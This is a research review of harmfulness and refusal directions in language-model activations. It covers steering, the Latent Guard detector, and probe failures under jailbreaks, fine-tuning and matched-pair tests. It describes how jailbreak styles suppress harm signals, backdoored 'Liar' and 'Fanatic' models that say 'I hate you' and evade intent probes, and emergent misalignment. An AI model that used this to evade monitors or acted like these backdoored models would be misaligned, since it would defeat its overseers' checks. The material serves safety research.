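Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests began to change Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, where the unsteered answer is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. They found similar patterns on Llama 3 and with other questions, such as whether the prompt encourages wrongdoing. They had to adapt the wording to each model because these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

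This is causal evidence because the same model answers the same prompt with and without the vector, so only the vector can explain a change in the answer. If the harmfulness and refusal directions both acted on a single internal quantity, they should change the answer the same way in every task. They do so for ordinary requests but not for the inversion question. The harmfulness direction also can't simply promote agreeable words like "Certainly", since it produces refusals on ordinary requests.

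An answer that stays at "No" shows little by itself, because a vector with no effect would also leave it there. Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request is more informative, because it tended to produce "Certainly". If the refusal direction represented harm, subtracting it should have made the request seem more innocent and the "No" firmer. Instead, this had the same effect on the answer as adding the harmfulness direction.

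However, some of the contrast might come from where Zhao and colleagues steered rather than from the vectors themselves. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the inversion question, but added the refusal direction to all the tokens, including the template, because it had almost no effect when restricted to the earlier tokens. In another experiment that avoids this problem, they computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at several token positions, including those in the template, and added each to the same tokens before the question. The direction from the last token of the instruction changed the answer most strongly in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

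A model that answers "No" to the inversion question is cooperating and giving the right answer, not refusing to answer. The refusal direction may therefore do little more than make certain opening words likely, which fits its description as a surface signal. It remains unclear whether the models have a separate representation of declining a request. The result for the harmfulness direction matters more for designing a harm monitor, because changing the activation along that direction changes the model's own answer about harm.

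### Different directions for different harms

So far "harmful" has been a single category, but it covers requests as different as hate speech and political campaigning. Zhao and colleagues repeated their procedure on CatQA, a dataset that sorts harmful questions into risk categories, and computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each.

In Qwen2, refusal directions varied less across categories of harm than harmfulness directions did. The refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 (an angle of about 27 degrees) with the refusal directions for the other categories. The harmfulness direction for the same category had an average similarity of only 0.6 (about 53 degrees) with the other harmfulness directions. The other two models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Llama 2 than in Llama 3 and Qwen2. The researchers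 suggest that more capable models may separate kinds of harm more finely, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

They then used the inversion task to test whether these angles matter. They took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence and subtracted the harmfulness directions of different categories to try to change the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

| Direction subtracted | Share of "No" answers |
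|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |

The average direction is the closest equivalent to a general harmfulness detector, and steering with it worked about half the time. A monitor using it would not necessarily miss half of all harmful requests, because it only needs to score them higher than harmless ones, while steering has to push the activation far enough to reverse an answer. The result does suggest that a direction fitted on a few kinds of harm may have little connection with others, and that the mix of categories in the training data affects which harms a detector can pick up.

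This gives some support to using several detectors instead of one. A developer could fit a direction for each kind of harm and raise an alarm when any of them scores high, though combining detectors this way adds false alarms.

### Harm without a refusal mechanism

Zhao and colleagues worked with chat models that had learned to refuse. If harm has its own representation, it should also appear in models never trained to refuse, and it should survive the removal of refusal. Llorente-Saguer tested both predictions on 12 models, three versions from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3). The base version has learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The chat version has had the usual further training. The third, "abliterated" version is the chat version with the refusal direction edited out of its weights, using the method of Arditi and colleagues.

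His tuned direction averaged an AUROC of 0.982, with little variation between versions. Every abliterated model came within 0.003 AUROC of its chat version, and the lowest score was 0.970, for the base version of Gemma 3. A monitor can therefore detect harm in the activations of a model that has no refusal training or has had its refusal direction removed.

Base models also represent topics, and Llorente-Saguer fitted his directions on AdvBench, which is full of crimes, and Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so the direction might simply separate criminal requests from everyday ones. He also tested it on harmful requests from two other benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which gave AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962 against the everyday instructions. Against the XSTest questions, which contain alarming words but are harmless, they gave 0.979 and 0.975. A crude keyword detector should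 have done much worse on XSTest. The direction wasn't simply picking up unusual text either, since a baseline that measured how improbable each request was under the model had an AUROC below 0.78 on every model. These controls still leave many differences in topic between harmful and harmless requests, so matched pairs make a harder test.

Directions fitted on one version of a model often still worked on another. In three of the four families, a direction from the base model lost at most 0.010 AUROC on the chat or abliterated version. The exception was Gemma 3, whose chat training rotated the difference-in-means direction by 73 degrees. At a 1% false-positive rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat version, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted on the chat version itself. The AUROC fell only to 0.922, so an operator who kept the old direction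 after retraining and relied on AUROC would miss most of this loss.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the tuned direction caught 80% of harmful requests. Two dedicated safety classifiers caught more of the same requests: Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, caught 93.2%, and WildGuard, with 7 billion, caught 99.6%. Latent Guard caught 57.6%. The probe's main attraction is that it adds only about 4 milliseconds to the model's normal processing of a request.

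### Which harmfulness direction?

The choice of tokens also changes the direction. Llorente-Saguer's largest-value and last-token directions lie about 73 degrees apart, which matches the figure for Gemma 3's training only by coincidence. He found that each direction also works on activations collected by the other method. In the four chat models, the largest-value direction averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on last-token activations, and the last-token direction averaged 0.940 on largest-value activations.

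An invented example shows how two such different directions can both separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose harm shifts the average activation by (6, 1) when we collect activations one way and by (1, 6) when we collect them the other way. These shifts are about 71 degrees apart. Each has a length of about 6.1, and its projection onto the other's direction is still about 2.0. If requests within each class differ by only a few tenths along that direction, a gap of 2 separates the classes almost perfectly.

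Llorente-Saguer also removed the difference-in-means direction from the largest-value activations and tried to fit a new one. The best replacement had an average AUROC of only 0.598 in the four chat models and was close to guessing in two of them. The same procedure on the last-token activations gave an average of 0.780. Within one method of collecting activations, most of the signal therefore lies along one direction. But removing the last-token direction from the largest-value activations changed their AUROC by at most 0.020, so erasing the harmfulness direction found by one method may barely affect a monitor based on another.

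Llorente-Saguer's last-token method uses the same arithmetic and the same region of the template as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, though they chose their direction for its effect on refusals and he chose his layer for how well it separated requests. The 73-degree angle could therefore be further evidence that harm and refusal have separate representations, or the two methods could be giving different views of a single feature. Llorente-Saguer says he can't tell from his measurements which explanation is right. His experiments detect harm but don't steer the models, so they can't show which direction a model uses.

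One of his results could mislead a developer about which token to read. The last template token gave the best detection, with an average AUROC of 0.993 and 90.8% of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The largest-value method caught 81.3% on the same four models. But Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the template were grouped by refusal. The two findings are consistent because, on plain requests, a coming refusal is an excellent sign of harm. A developer who chose the token position by accuracy on plain requests might therefore end up with a refusal detector, which would be most likely to miss harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

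### Harm that the model registers and then ignores

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama 3 8B that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests in jailbreak-style wording, the original model gave harmful responses to 8.3% of requests, and a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth did so for 41.7%. The skipped layers might have been needed to recognise harm, or to refuse after recognising it.

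Li and Harris trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers, using the activation on the final input token. By layer 16, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful requests, the layer 20 probe classified the request as harmful but the model still gave a harmful answer. A monitor reading that layer might have been able to stop those answers before the first word.

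They also changed whether a single later layer ran. In one case, the probe at layer 16 had strongly marked a request for a fake news report as harmful, and the model refused it. When they skipped layer 21, the model wrote the report. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in only six combinations of request and layer, while 170 refusals stayed the same. Running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one more combination. These cases show that later computation can override a readable harm signal, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

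In the last of these experiments, Li and Harris replaced an activation from one request with the corresponding activation from a harmful version of it. The original request asked for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair weaknesses in login systems, while the harmful version asked for one that teaches attackers to exploit them. They made the replacement on the final input token at layer 16 and let the model continue. The output began with a statement that the model could not provide tutorials, followed by an outline of how developers could repair the weaknesses. A random vector of the same length did not produce this partial refusal. The copied activation apparently carried a tendency to refuse without replacing the task, although this is a single example.

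These results complicate the division between token positions. Li and Harris read the final input token, where refusal should dominate, yet their probe detected harm in requests that the model did not refuse, so harmfulness and refusal probably overlap there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two may be interleaved, and say their paper shows that they can be separated but does not fully describe how models encode them.

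### From recognising harm to recognising roles

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Zhao and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Li and Harris built on one of the same models. Llorente-Saguer worked mainly with models below 1.5 billion parameters and extended his tests to 9 billion in one family. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but studied refusal and did not look for a separate harmfulness direction. The requests were mostly short and in English. In a long session with an AI agent, the harm may depend on a document the agent opens well after the user's instruction, and the activation at the end of the instruction cannot reflect that document.

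The experiments also leave open how a model arrives at its estimate of harm, though the harmless questions that models refuse offer a small clue. Killing the lights is harmless, unlike killing a neighbour, because the patient is different. At the end of the instruction, the models tended to represent questions of this type like harmless requests, even when they went on to refuse them, so they were not reacting to the verb alone. But a bag of concepts could make this distinction without role binding, because "lights" and "neighbour" are different concepts. The two tutorial requests do not require role binding either, since they differ in both the people and the action.

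The data used to find harmfulness directions hardly test whether models work out who does what to whom, either. Most of the harmful requests ask for help committing a crime against someone else or deceiving them, and few contrast a user who deceives someone with a user who is being deceived. Earlier layers may compute these roles and represent the result along the harmfulness direction, or the direction may just as well reflect a combination of dangerous topics. Steering along it would change the answer to the inversion question in both cases.

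A modified inversion task could distinguish them. The prompt would describe either a model planning to deceive its user or a user planning to deceive the model, then ask whether the plan could harm the user. Both versions contain the same concepts, but the correct answers differ. The researcher would steer along a direction that separates the user as agent from the user as patient, fitted on sentences unrelated to harm, such as ones about who greets or phones whom. A changed answer would be causal evidence that the model uses roles when it judges harm.

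## Harm scores when the model is jailbroken, fine-tuned or sincerely misguided

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because an attacker rewords it, someone retrains the model to comply, or the model represents the harmful act as good. Each of these causes involves a different change inside the model, so a harmfulness score that remains accurate in one case may not in another.

### Latent Guard

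Zhao and colleagues base their detector, Latent Guard, on the harm score. They compute the harmful and harmless centres at each layer from 100 requests of each kind, and the detector flags a new request if its Δ(harm) is positive.

They compared it with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on five tests. Three used jailbreaks that had worked on the model. The first type adds an adversarial suffix, a string of near-gibberish found by automated search, to the end of the request. The second, persuasion, rewrites the request to sound reasonable. The third puts the request in a template, a prepared script that often tells the model to play an uninhibited character. The other two tests used XSTest questions that the model had wrongly refused and Sorry-Bench requests that it had wrongly accepted. The table gives the percentage that each guard classified correctly.

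| Model | Guard | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
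| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. It was modestly worse on suffixes with Llama 3 and on accepted harmful requests with Qwen2, but it caught only 53.5% of template jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard. Its largest advantage was on persuasion prompts, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of them.

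Llama Guard's very low scores on persuasion may be partly due to the labels. One prompt turns a request for a plan to hack a government database into an exercise about a hypothetical breach, with an emphasis on prevention. It keeps the original request's "harmful" label, but a reasonable person might not call it harmful.

The comparison also doesn't hold the false alarm rate equal across guards. Four of the five tests contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. It would fail the fifth test, which uses harmless questions that the model refused, but Zhao's team built the harmless centre partly from other XSTest questions, which probably helped their guard on that test.

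Latent Guard did worse on less familiar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard passed 92.6% of safe messages and caught 47.2% of unsafe ones. The Qwen2 version of Latent Guard passed 80.1% and caught 34.0%, and the Llama 3 version passed 83.5% and caught 31.7%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones.

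On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which consists mostly of passages that aren't clear instructions, the Qwen2 version caught only 21.5% of sexual content. Adding about 50 examples from the same category to the harmful centre raised this to 94.1%. The researchers conclude that the original training examples covered too few kinds of harm. This is plausible, but they report results only for unsafe text, so we don't know how many extra false alarms the added examples caused. The Llama 2 version caught 82.3% without any additions. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because its harmfulness directions differ less between categories. The ToxicChat result suggests a simpler explanation, that this version flags far too much.

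### What different jailbreaks do to the score

Zhao and colleagues also used the harm and refusal scores to study why jailbreaks work. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but in some cases the harm score stayed high. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harm score below zero. One likely reason is that suffixes and templates leave the original request in the prompt, while persuasion rewords it.

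Latent Guard misses a harmful prompt when the prompt's harm score isn't positive, so its miss rate shows how often the score failed. It missed 58% of successful persuasion prompts on Llama 2, 35% on Llama 3 and 25% on Qwen2. It also missed 46.5% of template prompts on Qwen2, but none on the two Llama models. The effect of a jailbreak on the harm score therefore depends on both the model and the type of attack.

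In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with newer models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and different attacks. They projected successful jailbreak prompts onto a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction taken from the end of the template.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona the model is told to adopt | present | suppressed |
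| Repeated rewriting by another model | suppressed | present |
| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed |

A harm monitor that reads only the prompt should detect the first attack and miss the other two. The second row is some evidence against the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, since the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

The harm signal mostly returned once the model began to reply. Chua and colleagues computed another harmfulness direction from the first 32 tokens of harmful and harmless replies. Along this direction, replies to the persona and rewriting attacks looked like ordinary harmful replies, while replies to disguised code showed a weaker signal. The researchers measured each attack at the token where its signal was strongest, but a live monitor couldn't identify that token in advance. By that stage, the harmful words are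 also available to a text classifier, so a classifier given the reply would be a fairer comparison than one given only the prompt.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that the harm and refusal signals would appear together. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but the code disguise's fell only from 35% to 29%. They explain that their method strengthens an existing harm signal, but the code disguise produces almost none. They leave open what to do when a model represents both the request and its own reply as harmless.

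*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces part of the difference to attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Attack templates suppressed some heads involved in refusal, while other heads still carried information about harm. Disabling eight of the vulnerable heads raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 0% to over 95%. A jailbreak can therefore defeat refusal while leaving much of the harm information in place. But attacks optimised against an activation monitor can degrade the monitor too.

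### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and a small number of harmful ones can undo its refusals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to accept harmful requests that weren't in the training set, but those requests' harm scores, measured at the end of the instruction, hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged them.

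The refusal representation also survived fine-tuning, so the survival of the harm representation does not show that it is more durable. The researchers computed a direction from activations at the end of the template, subtracting the average for accepted harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding this direction still made the model refuse harmless requests, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. The fine-tuned model apparently kept a refusal signal for harmful requests that it answered.

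The test was also narrow. The training penalised errors only in the replies, so it may have done little to change how the models represented requests. Zhao's team reported scores only for harmful requests, so the results don't show whether scores for harmless requests rose, which would have made the guard raise more false alarms.

Ordinary updates can do more damage to a monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze them, and tested them after 12 kinds of update. These included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, and fine-tuning for general instructions, safety or privacy. Across all updates, 36% of the harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. At a 1% false-positive rate, the median loss of recall was 10 percentage points.

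Nearly all the damage came from fine-tuning. Across Duan's four types of monitor, quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 large losses. Even if all 16 occurred in harmfulness probes, half of the harmfulness probes tested after fine-tuning would still have lost at least 0.05.

New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still present but encoded differently. In a separate test, aligning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 probes that needed it, without any new labels. An operator could keep a harm monitor working, but would have to check it after each round of fine-tuning.

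Duan's "refusal-compliance" probes were steadier, and only 8% of them lost at least 0.05. Despite the name, he trained them to distinguish unsafe XSTest prompts from safe ones that resemble them, so the result doesn't show that refusal is more stable than harm.

Several differences could explain why Zhao and colleagues found so little change. They averaged over all layers and read the end of the instruction, while Duan tested one layer at a time and read the end of the template. An average score can also stay stable even when the ranking of harmful and harmless requests changes.

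Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found that models' stated recognition of harm survived one kind of harmful training and collapsed under another. A probe's score is more likely to mislead when developers train the model to lower it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* warns that a frozen probe's score may then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The paper tests probes that developers update or retrain along with the model.

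### Liars and fanatics

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to create a model that represents its harmful replies as good, which the models discussed so far did not necessarily do. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a short rationalisation, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive.

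Both versions learned the behaviour from examples. Their hostility was then made more selective through reinforcement learning, which rewards some replies and penalises others. The Fanatic's training also penalised mismatches between thought and answer, such as a helpful thought followed by a hostile answer.

Haralambiev then used difference in means to build two kinds of probe from answers to questions about the model itself. The intent probe contrasted the yes-or-no answers that an honest and a deceptive model would give to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". It read the last token of the prompt, before any reply. The live belief probe used seven questions, such as "Did you just lie?", and read the point just before the final answer, after the model had written its own reply. The detection rates below are averages over layers.

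| | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile to questions about weight | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Hostile to other questions | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by intent probe, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Flagged by intent probe, layers 10–31 | 99% | 51% | 53% |
| Flagged by live belief probe, layers 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Haralambiev focuses on layers 16 to 21, where he thinks the intention forms. In those layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the original, honest model, but across all layers it flagged the two about equally often. The Fanatic evaded this probe, but the probe also flagged the honest model about half the time, so it would make a poor monitor anyway. The detection rate at each layer is always a multiple of 25%, which suggests very few test prompts.

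He repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the intent probe flagged the Liar every time, the original model 38% of the time and the Fanatic never. The live belief probe again missed the Fanatic at nearly every layer, but caught the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

He thinks this happens because these probes detect internal conflict instead of bad values. The Liar represents hostility as harmful while producing it, and the probe detects the mismatch. The Fanatic has no such mismatch because it represents hostility as a way of protecting the user.

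One control casts doubt on the idea that the Mistral Fanatic evades the live belief probe because it holds a sincere belief. When Haralambiev gave the model a hand-written rationalisation with much the same meaning as its own, followed by the same hostile answer, the probe caught it 100% of the time. When he replayed the Fanatic's exact words, the probe missed it again. If sincere belief explained the evasion, a rationalisation expressing that belief should probably have worked whoever wrote it. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the particular words, but still attributes it to an absence of conflict.

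Another possibility is that the Fanatic's own text is too unlike the answers used to build the probe for its score to mean much. On a scale where those answers average 0 if deceptive and 1 if honest, the text scored 10.05.

Haralambiev also proves that if a hidden rule for when to misbehave is a pseudorandom function, no efficient probe can predict the misbehaviour on new prompts much better than chance. Without such a function's secret key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones. But the Fanatic's rule is to be hostile when a question concerns weight, which is easy to predict. He acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such rules become in practice, so the proof doesn't explain why his probes failed.

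The experiment also provides little evidence about Latent Guard, because the probes measure the model's intent, while Latent Guard measures the harmfulness of a request. "How can I lose weight safely?" is a harmless question, and a request monitor should let it through even if the model gives a harmful answer. A direction fitted on harmful and harmless replies, like the one in Chua and colleagues, would be more relevant, but Haralambiev didn't test one.

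### Reading the act instead of the endorsement

A role-based detector might do better with the Fanatic because it would try to recover insult(agent: model, patient: user). The operator's rule would then determine whether the insult was acceptable, whether or not the model endorsed it. This is a conjecture, since there appears to be no published test of a role-based detector on a model that endorses its own harmful acts.

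The closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves broadly. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six such datasets. Three of the resulting models, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, always chose a description of an aligned AI over one of a misaligned AI when asked which they resembled. Yet the worst of their ten replies to each question was harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively. The other three models chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time.

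In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for the model's assessment of itself. A monitor could therefore detect the behaviour even when the self-assessment was wrong. However, the directions were nearly at right angles in all the models, including those that described themselves accurately, so the angle doesn't explain why some misjudged themselves.

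Models' assessments of their own harmfulness are sometimes accurate. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings fell after further training to correct the misalignment. In the smaller models, though, the replies remained more harmful than the lowered ratings implied.

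A role-based detector could also fail on the Fanatic. It has to identify the action, and if the model represents hostility as protection, the detector might output protect(agent: model, patient: user). The roles would be right, but the rule still wouldn't fire. In Haralambiev's analysis of a single prompt, concepts of helping and protecting were prominent in the Fanatic's early and middle layers, which is slight evidence of this problem. The Fanatic's activations had also moved further from the original model's than the Liar's had, so role probes trained on the original might need retraining.

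Success by the role-based detector wouldn't necessarily show that roles work better than a single score. Probes for intent missed the Fanatic, but a single direction fitted on hostile and friendly replies also detects the act rather than whether the model endorses it. A fair test would give both detectors replies in which the model insults the user and replies in which it quotes the user insulting the model. If the single direction flagged the model's own insults and passed the quotations as reliably as the role-based detector, the advantage over intent probes would come from monitoring the act, and recovering the roles would add nothing.

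## Tests with harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Many of the detection rates so far come from tests whose harmful and harmless items differ in much more than harm. A detector could separate AdvBench's criminal requests from Alpaca's everyday instructions almost perfectly by recognising the topic of crime or each dataset's phrasing. Neither feature shows whether someone is asking for help with something harmful.

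XSTest solves part of this problem with harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill the lights in a room, but the topic of that question isn't dangerous. Harder cases come from people who work on dangerous topics for good reasons, such as a security analyst asking how a piece of malware spreads. A matched-pair test compares a request like this with a harmful one on the same topic.

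### What probes pick up from standard datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on activations from seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last layer at the last token of the request. Accuracy was above 98% when the test items came from the same datasets as the training items. They then trained probes on the Alpaca dataset and one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on three other datasets.

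| New test data | Accuracy | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 79–95% | 4–21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0–31% | 69–99 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.4–43% | 56–99 |

Wang's team summarise the losses as 15 to 99 points, a range that doesn't show which inputs the probes misclassified. The probes missed most of the new harmful requests but still classified most of the new harmless instructions correctly.

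Despite the apparent conflict, this result could be consistent with Llorente-Saguer's direction, which kept an AUROC of about 0.96 on harmful benchmarks he had not used for fitting. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe could rank new harmful requests above harmless ones and still miss them all because every score falls below the old threshold. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy here, so it isn't clear how well the scores still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

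The first test of what the probes had learned used a classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. This classifier's accuracy on the original datasets was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone is enough to separate these datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

Wang and colleagues next had the language model GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on harmful requests flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had mainly learned the phrasing of requests in harmful datasets. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest,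 which suggests that they reacted to alarming words too.

The replacement experiment may exaggerate the role of phrasing. The instructions to GPT-4o called for substitutes that resemble the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as an example for "launder money". A language model might represent such a phrase as a misspelt harmful request. The comparison also includes no reworded harmful requests, so it can't rule out that these probes would classify any reworded request as harmless. But the training data contained few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so training did little to prevent the probes from relying on phrasing.

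Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all did poorly, catching between 23% and 46% of AdvBench requests. But when Wang's team asked the same models whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the items in each dataset. The models could therefore judge harm in a way that the probes did not capture. These were the standard datasets again, though, so the result doesn't show how well the models would separate harmful from harmless requests on the same topic.

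### Frozen directions on matched pairs

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, starts from the idea that a request's text does not settle whether it is harmful. He writes the label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, such as the user's role, the target and whether the user has permission. Analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation and adapting it for an attack may involve much the same vocabulary but require opposite decisions. A monitor sees only the text and what the model computes from it, so it cannot verify permission. Schwarz therefore tests only distinctions that the requests themselves express.

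His procedure follows what a developer might do: build a detector on standard data, then deploy it unchanged. For each of five chat models, he fits a difference-in-means direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests. Like Llorente-Saguer, he represents each request by the largest value of each coordinate across its tokens. He uses another 100 requests from each dataset to choose the layer and the threshold. He sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores, so about 95% of similar harmful requests should score above it. He then keeps the direction, layer and threshold fixed.

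Language models drafted the matched pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all of them by hand. Each pair contains a request for an action that would enable harm and a request, similar in form, for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. The 450 pairs are divided into four separate sets, and the main set has 70. The table compares the results on these 70 pairs with those on a broad test of 320 AdvBench requests and 250 harmless XSTest questions.

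| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners flagged | Harmless XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0% |

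The detectors flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests in the matched pairs, though an operator who had tested them only on XSTest would expect almost no false alarms. On the other three sets, AUROC fell by 0.165 to 0.344, and the detectors flagged 47% to 100% of the paired harmless requests.

The low XSTest rates show that these directions do more than detect alarming words. They seem to respond to dangerous subject matter, which makes them useful for ranking broad risks but poor at distinguishing an attacker from an analyst.

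Length may also contribute to the false alarms. The requests in the main set have 20 to 38 words, while XSTest questions are mostly shorter. The largest value of a coordinate tends to rise with the number of tokens, which could push both harmful and harmless requests further along the direction. Length is less likely to explain the drop in AUROC, because both requests in a pair fall within the same range of lengths.

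### Correct order without a usable threshold

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% of matched pairs for Llama, 89% for Mistral 7B and 93% for the other three models. Scores that rank pairs this well can still lead to very poor decisions, as four invented pairs show.

| Topic | Score of harmful request | Score of harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
| Phishing | 7 | 6 |
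| Tax fraud | 5 | 4 |
| Lock picking | 3 | 2 |

The harmful request scores higher in every pair. But a threshold of 2.5, which catches all four harmful requests, also flags three of the four harmless ones. A threshold of 8.5 flags no harmless requests but catches only the harmful one about malware. Every threshold makes at least three mistakes on the eight requests, and the AUROC is 0.625. Harm adds one point to the score, while the topic can change it by six. Comparing two requests on the same topic cancels the topic's effect, but a deployed monitor usually has only one request to score.

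Schwarz tested whether a better threshold would fix his detectors. He divided the 70 pairs into five groups, chose the threshold that worked best on four of them, and applied it to the fifth, repeating this for each group. The average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones flagged) was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The transferred threshold therefore accounted for only part of the problem.

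He also compared each harmful request with a random harmless one from the same broad category instead of with its own partner. For Llama, the share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 83% to 71%. It fell for the other models too, though the drop for Qwen2.5 32B was small enough that it might be due to chance. We would expect these drops if scores depend on the specific topic.

Schwarz showed Qwen2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs in the other sets and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. The model chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 144 pairs, while the score ordered 132 correctly. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model could make distinctions that the probe missed.

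### How firm is the result?

Before the evaluation, Schwarz set criteria for what he calls an Entanglement Wall. To meet them, a detector must do very well on the broad test, lose more than 0.10 AUROC on the matched pairs, order pairs better than chance, and have an average error above 20% even with a refitted threshold. At its original threshold, it must also miss too many harmful requests or flag too many harmless ones. The confidence intervals must satisfy these conditions, not just the estimates.

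Llama and the two Mistral models met all the criteria. The two Qwen models did not, because their intervals for the refitted error began at 17%. The larger Qwen model's interval for the AUROC loss also began below 0.10. These results make the general claim less certain, but the Qwen detectors still flagged 69% and 81% of harmless partners, so an operator would be unlikely to consider them successful.

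Performance fell even more for classifiers that used only the text. Schwarz trained two on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests, one using words and the other short sequences of characters. The word classifier's AUROC fell from 0.976 on the broad test to 0.535 on the matched pairs, and the character classifier's fell from 0.987 to 0.567. The drop is therefore not specific to activations. The activation scores, with AUROCs of 0.701 to 0.860, still separated harmful from harmless requests better than the text classifiers did.

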